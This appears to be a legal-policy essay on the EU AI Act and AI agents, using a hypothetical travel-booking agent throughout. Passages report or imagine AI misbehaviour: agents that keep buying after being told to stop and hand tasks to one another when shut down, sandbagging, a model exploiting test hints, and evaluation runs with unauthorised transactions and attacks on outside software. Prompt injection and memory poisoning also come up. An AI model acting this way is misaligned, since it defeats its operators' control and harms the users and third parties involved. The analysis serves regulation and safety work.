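The outcome is less clear if the customer sues Anthropic directly. Anthropic's terms require the firm to cover claims "related to" its own or its users' inputs, and the request for a weekend in May was an input. But the customer would be complaining about what the model did with that input, so the firm could reasonably refuse. The firm would have a much weaker argument under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, because the claim plainly relates to the firm's application.

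If the customer uses an agent that OpenAI itself supplies, section 14 of the service terms makes the customer responsible for the agent's transactions. The customer must also give the agent suitable guidance on purchases and monitor the accounts it uses. Consumer law may limit how far OpenAI can rely on these terms. The argument that responsibility should follow knowledge also does little to justify them, because OpenAI trained the model and built the agent, and so knows more about it than a customer who only asked for a flight.

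## When must the companies behind an agent cooperate or sign an agreement?

The Act mostly lets a model provider and an agent builder write their own contract, but Article 25 limits that freedom when an agent is high-risk. Paragraph 4 requires the agent's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what help the suppliers will give. If one company turns another company's system into a high-risk one, paragraph 2 requires the original provider to cooperate. Neither paragraph affects the travel agent as long as it only books travel.

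The European Union rewrote both paragraphs in the Digital Omnibus and made breaches of them punishable by fines. None of the regulation's 47 recitals explains why. The best clue is MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, which reported a provisional agreement to extend the cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers.

### A written agreement with each supplier

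Article 25(4) applies to any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must together specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, given the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This goes further than Article 53, which entitles every builder to information about a model but not to access or help.

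A model that the builder reaches through an API almost certainly counts. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list, and the paragraph covers inputs that are "used" as well as "integrated", so it does not matter that the model stays on the laboratory's servers. The old text also suggested this, because its open-source exception left out general-purpose models, which would have been unnecessary if the paragraph had never covered them. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* describes suppliers whose tools, services or components "are incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which is what a builder does when it picks a model and writes the code that calls it.

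The exception covers companies that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, "other than general-purpose AI models". The article doesn't explain why it leaves these models out. A likely reason is that a model largely determines how an agent behaves, and a builder cannot work out from the weights what data the developer used or which risks it found. The result is still awkward, because the developer of an open-weight model may be exempt from giving builders the Annex XII documentation but has to sign an agreement with every company that puts the model into a high-risk system, including companies it doesn't know about.

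Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, proposes a narrower reading of Article 25(4), under which a supplier would have duties only if it had a direct contract with the provider of a high-risk system concerning that system. Otherwise, Schnurr argues, rules meant for high-risk AI would spread through the whole market for digital services. Agents are the main example, because they call outside services while they run. A company that runs a search engine may not know that a recruitment agent is using it, and offering the service for free is not enough to qualify for the open-source exception.

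The proposal works well for websites and search engines, but it is harder to apply to a model because many builders buy access from a cloud company and have no contract with the laboratory that trained the model. Schnurr would have the cloud company collect information from the laboratory and pass it to the builder. That is more practical than asking a builder to find and sign an agreement with every company upstream. But Article 25(4) mentions only agreements with the high-risk provider, so on this reading the laboratory would owe the cloud company only what their own contract required. Schnurr acknowledges this gap and wants the regulator to issue guidance on it.

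Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their marketing or other conduct shows that they knew of such a use and accepted it. The wording of Article 25 is against this, because paragraph 4 lacks the opt-out in paragraph 2, and lawmakers kept that difference when they rewrote both. A builder that ignored a supplier's ban would still be in breach of contract and could lose access to the model.

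### When someone else repurposes the system

Suppose a hotel group subscribes to the travel firm's booking agent and then uses it to read CVs and shortlist receptionists. This changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, so under Article 25(1) the hotel group becomes its provider. The travel firm is no longer the provider of that specific system, but under Article 25(2) it must "closely cooperate" with the hotel group.

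The Omnibus spelled out what this includes, where relevant. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on the Commission's help site, reproduces the new list:

- "technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the requirements laid down in Article 16", which sets out the duties of high-risk providers;
- information about "known limitations and failure modes";
- "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation".

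The travel firm would have to disclose that its agent sometimes confuses dates, which matters to anyone using it to schedule interviews. The firm might also set up a test account where the hotel group can run sample CVs. Documentation is harder, because the firm never had to write any to the high-risk standard. The phrase "making available" suggests handing over existing files, but "sufficient" suggests that the firm may have to write more.

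The travel firm can avoid these duties fairly easily, because the paragraph does not apply if the firm "has clearly specified" that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. (Read literally, this exception would also cancel the rule that the firm stops being the provider, but the rest of the sentence mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation.) For a firm that really does sell only a booking agent, a sentence in the instructions and the contract should be enough. Such a sentence is easy to add, so many providers probably will, and the new list may seldom apply.

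The list also leaves out most model providers. Article 25(2) applies to the company that first put the *system* on the market, which here is the travel firm, because the laboratory supplied only a model. The laboratory would be the first provider if the hotel group had repurposed the laboratory's own finished agent, or perhaps an agent toolkit that counted as a system once it ran on the laboratory's model. The explicit duties to disclose failure modes and open a system for testing therefore do not cover a laboratory that supplies only an API. A builder that wants the same things from that laboratory has to rely on the vaguer wording of paragraph 4.

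### The travel firm builds a recruitment agent

Suppose the travel firm itself adapts its agent to screen job applicants and sells it to employers. The firm has to rely on Article 25(4) rather than Article 25(2), because no other company put the earlier system on the market.

The new agent takes CVs from an employer's database, has the laboratory's model compare them with the job description, and ranks the applicants. It also uses a paid service to check that certificates are genuine, and it opens links to applicants' portfolios in the laboratory's hosted browser. The firm built the agent's loop and memory with an open-source toolkit.

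| Supplier | Does Article 25(4) apply? | What the firm can reasonably ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, for the model | Yes | Known risks and bias tests, data governance, changes in performance, a stable version to test, relevant logs |
| Laboratory, for the hosted browser | Yes | Which sites it blocks, what it stores, known security weaknesses |
| Certificate-checking service | Yes | Error rates, countries and types of certificate covered, notice of changes |
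| Maker of the open-source toolkit | No | Nothing beyond what it publishes |
| Maker of a paid toolkit, if the firm used one | Yes | Known faults, security updates, how to record the agent's steps |
| Websites the agent opens | Probably not | Nothing |

The last row depends on the meaning of "supplies". An applicant who puts a portfolio online does not supply a service to the recruitment agent in any ordinary sense, even though the agent reads the page and may change the ranking because of it. If the laboratory published the toolkit itself under an open-source licence, the exemption would cover the toolkit but not the model.

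The entries for the laboratory draw on Schnurr, who suggests what suppliers might share for each requirement for high-risk systems. For risk management (Article 9), the suggestions include the risks to fundamental rights that the supplier has found and the scope of its tests. For data governance (Article 10), they include known gaps in the training data and the results of bias assessments. For accuracy and robustness (Article 15), they include how performance varies between settings and what can degrade it. Schnurr presents these categories as a starting point for discussion, so a laboratory could dispute any of them.

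However, the firm has to tie each request to a specific duty under the Act, and the laboratory can decline any request that doesn't meet this condition. According to Schnurr, a supplier must at least provide whatever the firm needs to comply and "cannot reasonably obtain by its own means". The firm can test for itself whether the agent ranks two CVs differently when they differ only in the applicant's name, so the laboratory might call its own figures helpful but unnecessary. The firm has a stronger claim to information about how the laboratory checked its training data for bias, since testing the agent wouldn't reveal this, as long as Article 10 covers the data used to train another company's model.

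The firm's software can log every request it sends and every reply, but the firm normally cannot see records on the laboratory's servers, such as which version of the model answered. Providers of high-risk systems only have to keep logs under their control, so the firm would not break that rule by lacking the laboratory's logs, but it might still need them to find out why a ranking went wrong.

The agreement can also cover unannounced changes to the model, which the Model Documentation Form leaves open. Schnurr recommends that suppliers send some information without being asked, because a builder cannot request details of an update it does not know about. If a new version of the model ranked older applicants lower, the firm would want to know before employers had used it for a month.

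The duty begins on 2 December 2027, when the part of Chapter III that contains Article 25 starts to apply to the Annex III areas. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* lists employment as one of those areas. In practice the firm needs its agreements earlier, because it has to finish its documentation and conformity assessment before it can sell the agent.

If the firm starts selling the agent before that date, the exemption for systems already on the market means it has no high-risk duties that the laboratory could help with, so it probably cannot demand an agreement either. But if the laboratory retired the model in 2028 and the change to a new one ended the exemption, the firm would have to meet all the high-risk requirements at once while negotiating with its suppliers.

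### Model contract terms

Under Article 25(4), the AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, free of charge and in an easily usable format. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 90*, the purpose is to make cooperation along the value chain easier. The AI Office does not appear to have published any model terms yet. The Omnibus left a small inconsistency, because the sentence on model terms still omits "AI model" from its list of tools, services, components and processes. Since models are components of AI systems under recital 97, the AI Office could presumably cover them anyway.

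The Commission also does not seem to have published guidelines on value-chain responsibilities yet, though *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among those it planned to develop in 2026. Technical standards could help show what the "state of the art" is, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, counts only one published harmonised standard, on quality management.

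The nearest public template is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document for public bodies that buy AI systems. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the clauses as non-binding, and the Commission states that they are not its official position. The clauses' rules on risk management, logs and human oversight apply to AI systems in general and contain nothing specific to agents.

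The clauses also cover a different contract. If a city bought the recruitment agent, they would govern the travel firm's duties to the city, not the laboratory's duties to the firm. A drafting note on the data clause assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to all the data sets used to develop the system. But the firm has never seen the laboratory's training data, and a laboratory that sells API access on standard terms is not really its subcontractor. An optional clause would also require the firm to explain how the developers obtained and edited the data. A small builder could therefore promise a public customer information it cannot get.

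Before the Act was final, Sanchez-Graells argued in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that trustworthy AI requires much more than reliance on model clauses. This criticism applies even more strongly to agents, because the buyer's contract may not bind the company that trained the model.

### Can a small builder negotiate?

A three-person firm cannot rewrite a large laboratory's API contract, so Article 25(4) may well produce a standard annex that the laboratory drafts and the firm accepts. Schnurr concedes that differences in power and information may prevent the parties from agreeing on everything, and that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it matters most.

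Laboratories that want customers in recruitment, credit or education have a commercial reason to help them comply, and builders can choose suppliers that do. A standard annex can be reasonable, because a laboratory with thousands of customers cannot negotiate with each of them. Schnurr also warns that too many broad requests would delay the legitimate ones. The parties cannot waive the duty once it applies. They can decide how to cooperate, but the arrangement must enable the builder to comply.

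CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to its paper, and some of them would gain from narrower duties for suppliers. CERRE states that its research is independent, and Schnurr's points about feasibility are reasonable regardless of who sponsored the paper. The proposed opt-out deserves more suspicion because large suppliers would benefit from it and paragraph 4 does not support it.

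The reply based on market incentives is weakest for the smallest builders, who gain little by changing supplier if they all need one of a few leading models and every laboratory offers a similar annex. The new fines should help more, because a laboratory that refuses to cooperate now risks a fine as well as the loss of a customer. But Article 25(4) places the duty to agree on both sides. Without an agreement, the travel firm is also in breach and has to delay its product, while the laboratory keeps selling to other customers. The fines also apply only to "providers and operators", which may exclude the certificate-checking service, since it supplies neither a model nor an AI system.

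Standard contracts are therefore acceptable if someone other than the laboratory helps decide what they contain. Model contract terms from the AI Office would give small builders a text to cite, and a laboratory that offered less than those terms would have to explain why. The terms would be most useful well before December 2027, while builders are still choosing which AI models to use.

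## How do autonomy and tool use count as risk factors?

Article 25 applies only once an agent does high-risk work, such as screening job applicants, but a model's autonomy and tool use can matter for any kind of agent. They can contribute to a model being classified as a systemic-risk model, which brings its provider under Article 55. A provider already under Article 55 must consider them when assessing how its model could harm the EU as a whole.

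### Two routes into the systemic-risk class

*Article 51* sets out two ways to classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which should be assessed with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Under point (b), the European Commission can decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from a scientific panel of independent experts.

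The presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to point (a) and depends on training compute, regardless of autonomy or tool use. A model trained with 5×10^24 operations therefore falls outside the presumption, even if it can work in a browser for hours.

Tools do come up when a provider contests the presumption by arguing, under *Article 52* of the AI Act, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. In its guidelines, the European Commission strongly advises such a provider to describe anything that may bear on the model's capabilities, including expected tool use. The burden of proof is on the provider. If the Commission accepts the arguments and the provider later connects the model to a tool that runs code, this could be a substantial change in the facts, which would require the provider to notify the Commission again.

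A provider probably can't get a model out of the systemic-risk class just by withholding tools. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model, and withholding a browser from a model that could use one looks much like a safeguard. Customers could also connect their own browser.

The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. The text of July 2026 still has the original figure. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter write that they drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to consider raising the threshold or adding measures of capability.

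The threshold can also miss capable models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) argues that efficiency gains, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) undermine the threshold. Reinforcement learning matters for agents because it is a common way to teach models to use tools.

### Could the Commission designate a small model?

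Suppose the developer of the travel firm's open-weight model has trained it further to use tools. The model now handles bookings, purchases and small programming jobs about as well as the laboratory's much larger model. Its original training took about 2.7×10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold, and the extra training added little to that total.

This model might legally be in the class already. Point (a) depends on capabilities, so a small model that matches the most advanced ones qualifies without any decision by the Commission. But its developer could hardly know, because the Commission does not appear to have specified which benchmarks count. Under the Commission's guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify.

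*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and comparing it with a reference model's. Each benchmark's weight would come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few underlying factors that best explain the differences between models' scores. The researchers wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but the views are their own rather than the Commission's.

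Two of the six benchmarks they suggest suit agents: SWE-Bench Verified, where a model fixes real bugs in software projects, and MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. But their worked example uses only the other four, which test knowledge, science, mathematics and short programming problems. To save effort, they would also rule out models that do badly on individual benchmarks. This could rule out the small model for its weak science answers before anyone had tested it as an agent.

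Autonomy and tool use are more likely to count in designation under point (b), where the Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first four as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the types of input and output. Point (e), as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its "level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". Point (f) covers the model's impact on the internal market.

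The small model scores low on parameters and compute but high on point (e). The European Commission states in its answer on agents that the level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so "decisive" is best read as meaning that these factors can settle a close case. A model that used tools well but was otherwise unremarkable would probably not qualify for designation.

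The legal test is whether the model's capabilities or impact are "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. Equivalent capabilities are hard for a small model to reach, because the most advanced models are also getting better at agentic work. Equivalent impact may be easier, because a small model costs less to run and companies can afford to run far more copies of it. In an earlier Q&A, the European Commission described designation as a way to capture models with equivalent impact, and mentioned the number of users, scalability and access to tools. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports on another Joint Research Centre study, which proposes the number of people using a model as a key indicator.

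However, Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If the Commission designated a small model for its impact alone, the provider would have to assess risks that, by definition, come from capabilities its model lacks. A court could avoid this result by accepting an equivalent impact in place of high-impact capabilities. That seems the better reading, because otherwise the words "or an impact" would have no effect. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues more generally that the Act turns the uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category instead of resolving it.

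It is also unclear whose tools count under point (e). Downloaded weights have no tools until a builder connects some. If only the developer's own tools count, the tool criterion will rarely matter for open-weight models. If builders' tools count too, a developer could enter the class because of tools that builders connected. Since point (e) is about evaluations, the Commission could sensibly look at how the model performs with the tools builders normally give it.

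The Commission also designates models individually. An agent that divides its work among five small models may be more capable than any one of them, but Annex XIII has no criterion for the combination. The Commission could therefore close only part of the gap that Hacker and Holweg found for agents built from smaller models.

The Commission could therefore designate the small model, and its case would be strongest if the model were both a capable agent and very widely used. But the drafters of the safety chapter wanted its duties to stay with a handful of frontier developers, and a small company might struggle to meet them. Skill at a harmless task such as booking holidays would be a poor reason to impose those duties. The Commission would have a much better reason to designate a small model that anyone could download and that carried out cyberattacks nearly as well as the largest models.

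The developer's new duties would begin when the Commission informed it of the decision. After six months, the developer could ask for a reassessment if it had new reasons. A systemic-risk model loses the open-source exemption, so the developer would have to give builders the Annex XII information, which would benefit the travel firm.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under the AI Act as of early December 2026. Article 52(6) requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but no official list seems to be public. This is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to designate models, because providers of the largest models have to notify it themselves, and the panel that can send qualified alerts did not hold its second regular meeting until 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

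The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, but under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. It classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The resulting duties concern the search function, which has 159.1 million users, and do not depend on how autonomous the underlying model is.

### How a provider identifies systemic risks

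Once a model is in the class, its provider must identify the systemic risks it creates. Appendix 1.2 of the safety chapter (Samwald et al.) splits the Act's definition of systemic risk into three "essential characteristics": the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. The appendix also lists six "contributing characteristics", which inform the analysis but are not required: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with its reach, materialises quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm.

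Under Measure 2.1, a signatory identifies risks as follows:

1. It lists risks that could come from the model and could be systemic, using the five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It takes into account general research and forecasts, what it knows about its own and similar models (including incidents and near misses), and relevant information from bodies such as the AI Office and the scientific panel.
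2. It analyses the relevant characteristics of those risks, such as their nature (Appendix 1.2) and their sources (Appendix 1.3).
3. It decides from this analysis which of the listed risks are systemic.
4. It adds the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever the first three steps produced.

Measure 2.2 then requires the signatory to write scenarios describing how each identified risk might materialise. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate". The signatory uses the scenarios for risk modelling and to help decide how to test the AI model. If the signatory decides at step 3 that a risk is not systemic, it does not have to write a scenario for it, and the later steps of the assessment do not cover it.

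### Sources of risk

Autonomy and tool use enter this process at step 2, through Appendix 1.3. The appendix sorts sources of risk into a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do), and its affordances and other factors (what its configuration and setting allow). The table shows the entries most relevant to agents.

| Type of source | Entry in Appendix 1.3 | Example from the travel agent |
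|---|---|---|
| Capability | Operating autonomously | The model gets through thirty rounds without help |
| Capability | Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | It plans a two-week trip with six connections |
| Capability | Using tools, including computer use | It fills in an airline's booking form |
| Propensity | "Colluding" with other AI | It settles on a higher price with a hotel's sales agent |
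| Propensity | Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI | Two relatives' agents book hotels in different towns |
| Affordance | Access to tools, including other AI systems | The firm connects a browser and a payment tool |
| Affordance | Level of human oversight | Nobody approves payments |
| Affordance | Interactions with other AI systems | The agent negotiates with hotels' agents |

The table lists autonomy and tool use as both capabilities and affordances. The laboratory can test whether its model can work alone, but the travel firm decides whether anyone approves payments. A laboratory that considered only capabilities would overlook the builder's decisions. On a page about joint testing with other countries' AI safety institutes, the European Commission attributes the novel risks of agents to reduced human oversight, which is often the builder's choice.

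The Commission's list of the parts of Appendix 1.3 that concern agents omits tool use as a capability and both propensities. The Commission introduces the list with "for example", so the omission does not mean that signatories can ignore them.

These entries are sources of risk, not risks in themselves. The chapter's glossary defines a source as a factor that, "alone or in combination with other factors", might give rise to systemic risk. A provider can let its model fill in booking forms, but it must consider what this ability could lead to when combined with, for example, long-horizon planning and weak oversight.

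It is sensible to treat autonomy as a risk factor rather than a systemic risk in itself, because most agents use tools with little supervision and never endanger society. Otherwise, providers would need safeguards against the feature customers pay for. But a provider can work through the list of factors one at a time and never examine the combinations, which create most of the danger.

### How the sources feed the four specified risks

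Every signatory has to identify the four specified risks for each systemic-risk model, so sources related to agents always have somewhere to count.

Loss of control is the risk most closely connected to autonomy and tool use. Samwald and colleagues define it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Autonomy and planning could allow a model to work towards a goal its operators do not share. Its tools determine how it could resist an order to stop, and the level of oversight determines how soon anyone would notice. Collusion between models matters if one is supposed to supervise another.

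For cyber offence, the chapter mentions automated vulnerability discovery and attack scaling. Both are typical work for an agent, which can run a program, read the error message and try again many times. The risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. An agent that can plan long projects and operate software could lower those barriers further than a chatbot that only answers questions.

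Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. An agent with email accounts could hold thousands of personalised conversations at once. In March 2026, providers that signed the Code discussed scenarios for this risk in settings that included chatbots, third-party applications and agentic systems, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. A signatory would now find it hard to defend testing for manipulation only in its own chat window.

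Measure 4.1 limits how much affordances matter when signatories later decide whether a specified risk is acceptable. Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities. They may add propensities, risk estimates and other suitable metrics, but they cannot define a tier by affordances alone. If builders remove the approval step from thousands of agents, the model can do nothing new, so it would stay in the same tier if tiers are based only on capabilities. The provider must still reflect the change when it estimates the probability and severity of harm.

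### When another agent risk would be systemic

Any other risk counts as systemic only if it meets the Act's definition, and most agent failures do not. A ticket for the wrong month, for example, has no significant impact on the EU market, even if 300 customers get one.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* also describes memory poisoning, where malicious content stays in an agent's memory and affects later tasks. One such attack could reach many agents built on the same model and cause great harm. But a weaker model may be even easier to trick, so it is doubtful that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

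The word "specific" seems to require more than a risk that grows with capabilities, because Appendix 1.2 lists that separately as a contributing characteristic. It can hardly require that weaker models pose no such risk, since they can also help with cyberattacks, and cyber offence is one of the four specified risks. A workable reading is that the capabilities of the most advanced models must be what makes the risk serious for the EU as a whole. The chapter's recital (i) gives this reading some support, because it tells signatories, in cases of doubt, to interpret the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm as well as the definition.

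On this reading, prompt injection could count as systemic if attackers used it to hijack agents so capable that companies trust them with their servers and bank accounts, but not merely because it makes a chatbot give silly answers. The chapter's drafters seem to favour a narrower test. In the same statement, they ask the Commission to set enforcement priorities that apply the duties only to risks specific to "the frontier of capabilities". This would spare providers from assessing every possible misuse, but it could also exclude harms that arise mainly because a model is so widely used.

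For risks outside the Code's four specified systemic risks, Measure 4.1 allows providers to use other acceptance criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable. A provider could then, for example, set a limit based on how many agents run in one market.

### Many copies of the same travel agent

Suppose 400 travel firms have built agents on the laboratory's model. A rail strike begins, and 200,000 of these agents start looking for other ways to get their customers home. Each opens about 30 pages within ten minutes, for a total of 6 million page requests, or 10,000 a second. Because the agents share a model and have similar instructions, most of them go to the same few booking sites. Many hold a seat on one flight while they check another, so other agents find fewer seats and hurry to buy. Fares jump, and two of the sites go down. All this happens without any agent making a mistake by its own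 customer's standards or any firm breaking the usage policy.

At step 1 of Measure 2.1, the laboratory should list this risk, because the standard is only that the risk "could" be systemic and the examples in Appendix 1.1 include risks to critical sectors and economic security. But this step doesn't expressly direct the laboratory to consider many copies acting at once, so a team that considers only what one agent could do might miss the strike. The glossary does cover all the versions of a model that create a risk "in aggregate", but a version is a configuration of the model, so 200,000 identical agents may all be running a single version.

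If the risk is on the list, it looks serious in the step 2 analysis. Appendix 1.3 lists most of its sources: autonomy, access to tools, mis-coordination, interaction with other AI systems, the number of users, and the ability to run many copies in parallel. The risk also has several contributing characteristics, since it depends on reach, develops within minutes, and can cascade from one site to the next.

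The laboratory would probably drop this risk at step 3. The effects could spread across the value chain, but losing two booking sites for a few hours is not a significant impact on the EU market. The risk is also not specific to high-impact capabilities, because much simpler programs can overload a website or hold seats. The laboratory would then not develop a scenario for it under Measure 2.2. That seems the right result for a brief disruption to travel booking, though the laboratory might still limit how fast agents can open pages through its hosted browser.

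The result changes if the copies buy electricity, freight and food for thousands of companies. Suppose they forecast prices several days ahead and adjust to one another's purchases, and a false report of a shortage makes them all stockpile at once. The damage could reach many industries across the EU. A simple program could not do this work, and companies would trust an agent with it only because the model is highly capable. This risk plausibly passes step 3, and the laboratory would have to write a scenario for it. Samwald and colleagues give no further guidance on such interactions, so a laboratory could still argue that ordinary trading software creates much the same risk.

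In a third version, the travel agents keep buying after their operators tell them to stop, and pass the task to one another when someone shuts one down. This is loss of control, which the laboratory must identify as a risk for every systemic-risk model, so the risk does not have to pass step 3. The laboratory could still leave this multi-agent case unexamined under Measure 2.2, because it chooses its own scenarios and might write only about a single runaway agent. The AI Office could question that choice, since the Model Report must describe how the laboratory modelled the risk.

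A provider may have to reconsider a risk it dropped before release, because near misses and monitoring results feed back into step 1. Under the chapter's recital (g), providers should also extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. If the laboratory expects 2 million travel agents next year, it should therefore consider what would happen with that many. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could support these assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

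In the rail strike, the laboratory is the only company that could see the pattern forming across all 400 firms, because every request passes through its servers. If each firm had downloaded an open-weight model instead, the model's developer would see none of this traffic and would have to rely on reports from builders and the booking sites.

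## How must a model be tested for use in agents?

A signatory that has identified a systemic risk and written scenarios for it must test whether its model could cause them. Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter govern how closely the tests must resemble customers' use of the model, for instance with browsers, payment tools and time to work.

Under Measure 3.2, signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art and suit both the model and the risk. Samwald and colleagues give examples ranging from question sets and benchmarks to simulations and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers have a chance of finding behaviour they did not expect. Appendix 3 sets detailed requirements for the full risk assessment before release. Between full assessments, signatories can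 use lighter checks, such as automated tests, that do not meet these requirements.

Test results must be accurate for the test setting, a fair guide to behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Accuracy is harder to achieve with agents, because a model that can explore its test environment may find hints there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, describes a test in which the model had to pick out working protein designs from five candidates without knowing how many worked. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one design worked, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has since retired the test.

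### Which agents must the tests resemble?

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means bringing out the full range of what a model can do. A signatory can vary the scaffolding, tools, prompts and amount of computing the model may use on a task, or fine-tune the model for the test. The aim is to avoid underestimating the model, including when it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

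The signatory must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in its risk scenarios. If a scenario involves a criminal group that builds its own hacking agent, a test with a simple loop and one attempt per task is not enough. The appendix doesn't specify how skilled or well funded such a group is. The chapter's glossary does describe outside attackers, but for the separate purpose of protecting model weights from theft. It compares them to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A signatory could reasonably use that description for a cyberattack scenario, though it doesn't have to.

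The tests must also match the model's expected use, for example through "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Equivalent scaffolding need not be identical, so the laboratory can use its own browser and a simulated payment tool instead of asking for the travel firm's code. The laboratory must take into account integrations that it or others are planning or considering for the model. It must also take into account integrations already in use with similar models, including competitors' models, but only if it knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. If it knows that travel agents with payment tools already run on a competitor's similar model, it should expect them to run on its own model too.

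The condition about knowledge gives laboratories another reason to learn little about customers' agents, but Measure 3.1 reduces that incentive. It requires signatories to gather model-independent information about each risk, suggests market analyses as one method, and requires them to use that information when they design their tests. A laboratory unaware of agents that make payments would have trouble defending its research. Banning such agents in its usage policy would not be enough to exclude them, and a developer that publishes its weights can exclude almost nothing.

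These testing requirements, like the rest of the safety chapter, apply only to systemic risks, so the provider does not have to test how often its model makes ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong month.

### How much the setup changes the result

The best recent evidence that these requirements matter comes from experiments that changed a model's setup but not the model itself. In one, OpenAI placed four models in simulated workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales applications. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complex, but every task had a safe solution. Each model did the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to ask the user for approval, such as before a purchase.

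GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transaction rate was 38.0% without the confirmation policy and 7.4% with it. The newer GPT-6 Astra's rate fell less, from 6.8% to 4.3%, because it was already low. The tasks were deliberately adversarial, so these rates overstate the danger in ordinary use. But the travel firm's agent pays without asking anyone, so a laboratory that tested only with a confirmation policy would learn little about that agent.

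The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. To make progress, the model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. These rates may not carry over to real networks, because other language models simulated all the tools and Astra often considered that the setting might be fake. The difference between the two rates is still a strong reason to test with the vague instructions that many builders will write.

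The length of an assignment also affects the results. OpenAI gave Astra a series of related office tasks in one persistent environment, where the limits of its authority often changed without the user explicitly saying so. In runs of seven tasks, 8.6% contained a moderate overstep, such as carrying information from one task into another. In runs of twelve, 19.7% did. If every task carried the same independent risk, the rate for twelve tasks would be only about 14%. The extra increase could be noise, or the model could be losing track of its limits as work accumulates. None of the runs ended in a severe breach.

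Models usually show more capability when given a larger computing budget. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 88.0% of the 262 tasks in SRE-Bench on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Each task requires the model to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The four-attempt figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can try again, while the first-attempt figure is relevant for an agent that books travel and pays once.

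The largest reported effect of scaffolding is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests models in unfamiliar environments. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's reported score as 99.9%, while Beam, which sells AI agents, puts the model at about 66% with standard scaffolding. Beam concludes that scaffolding accounts for about a third of the final score. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments above, because Beam benefits commercially from that conclusion and the two runs may have differed in other ways. But if even half of the gap is due to scaffolding, a provider could badly underestimate a model by testing it with a plain loop.

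### Realism has costs

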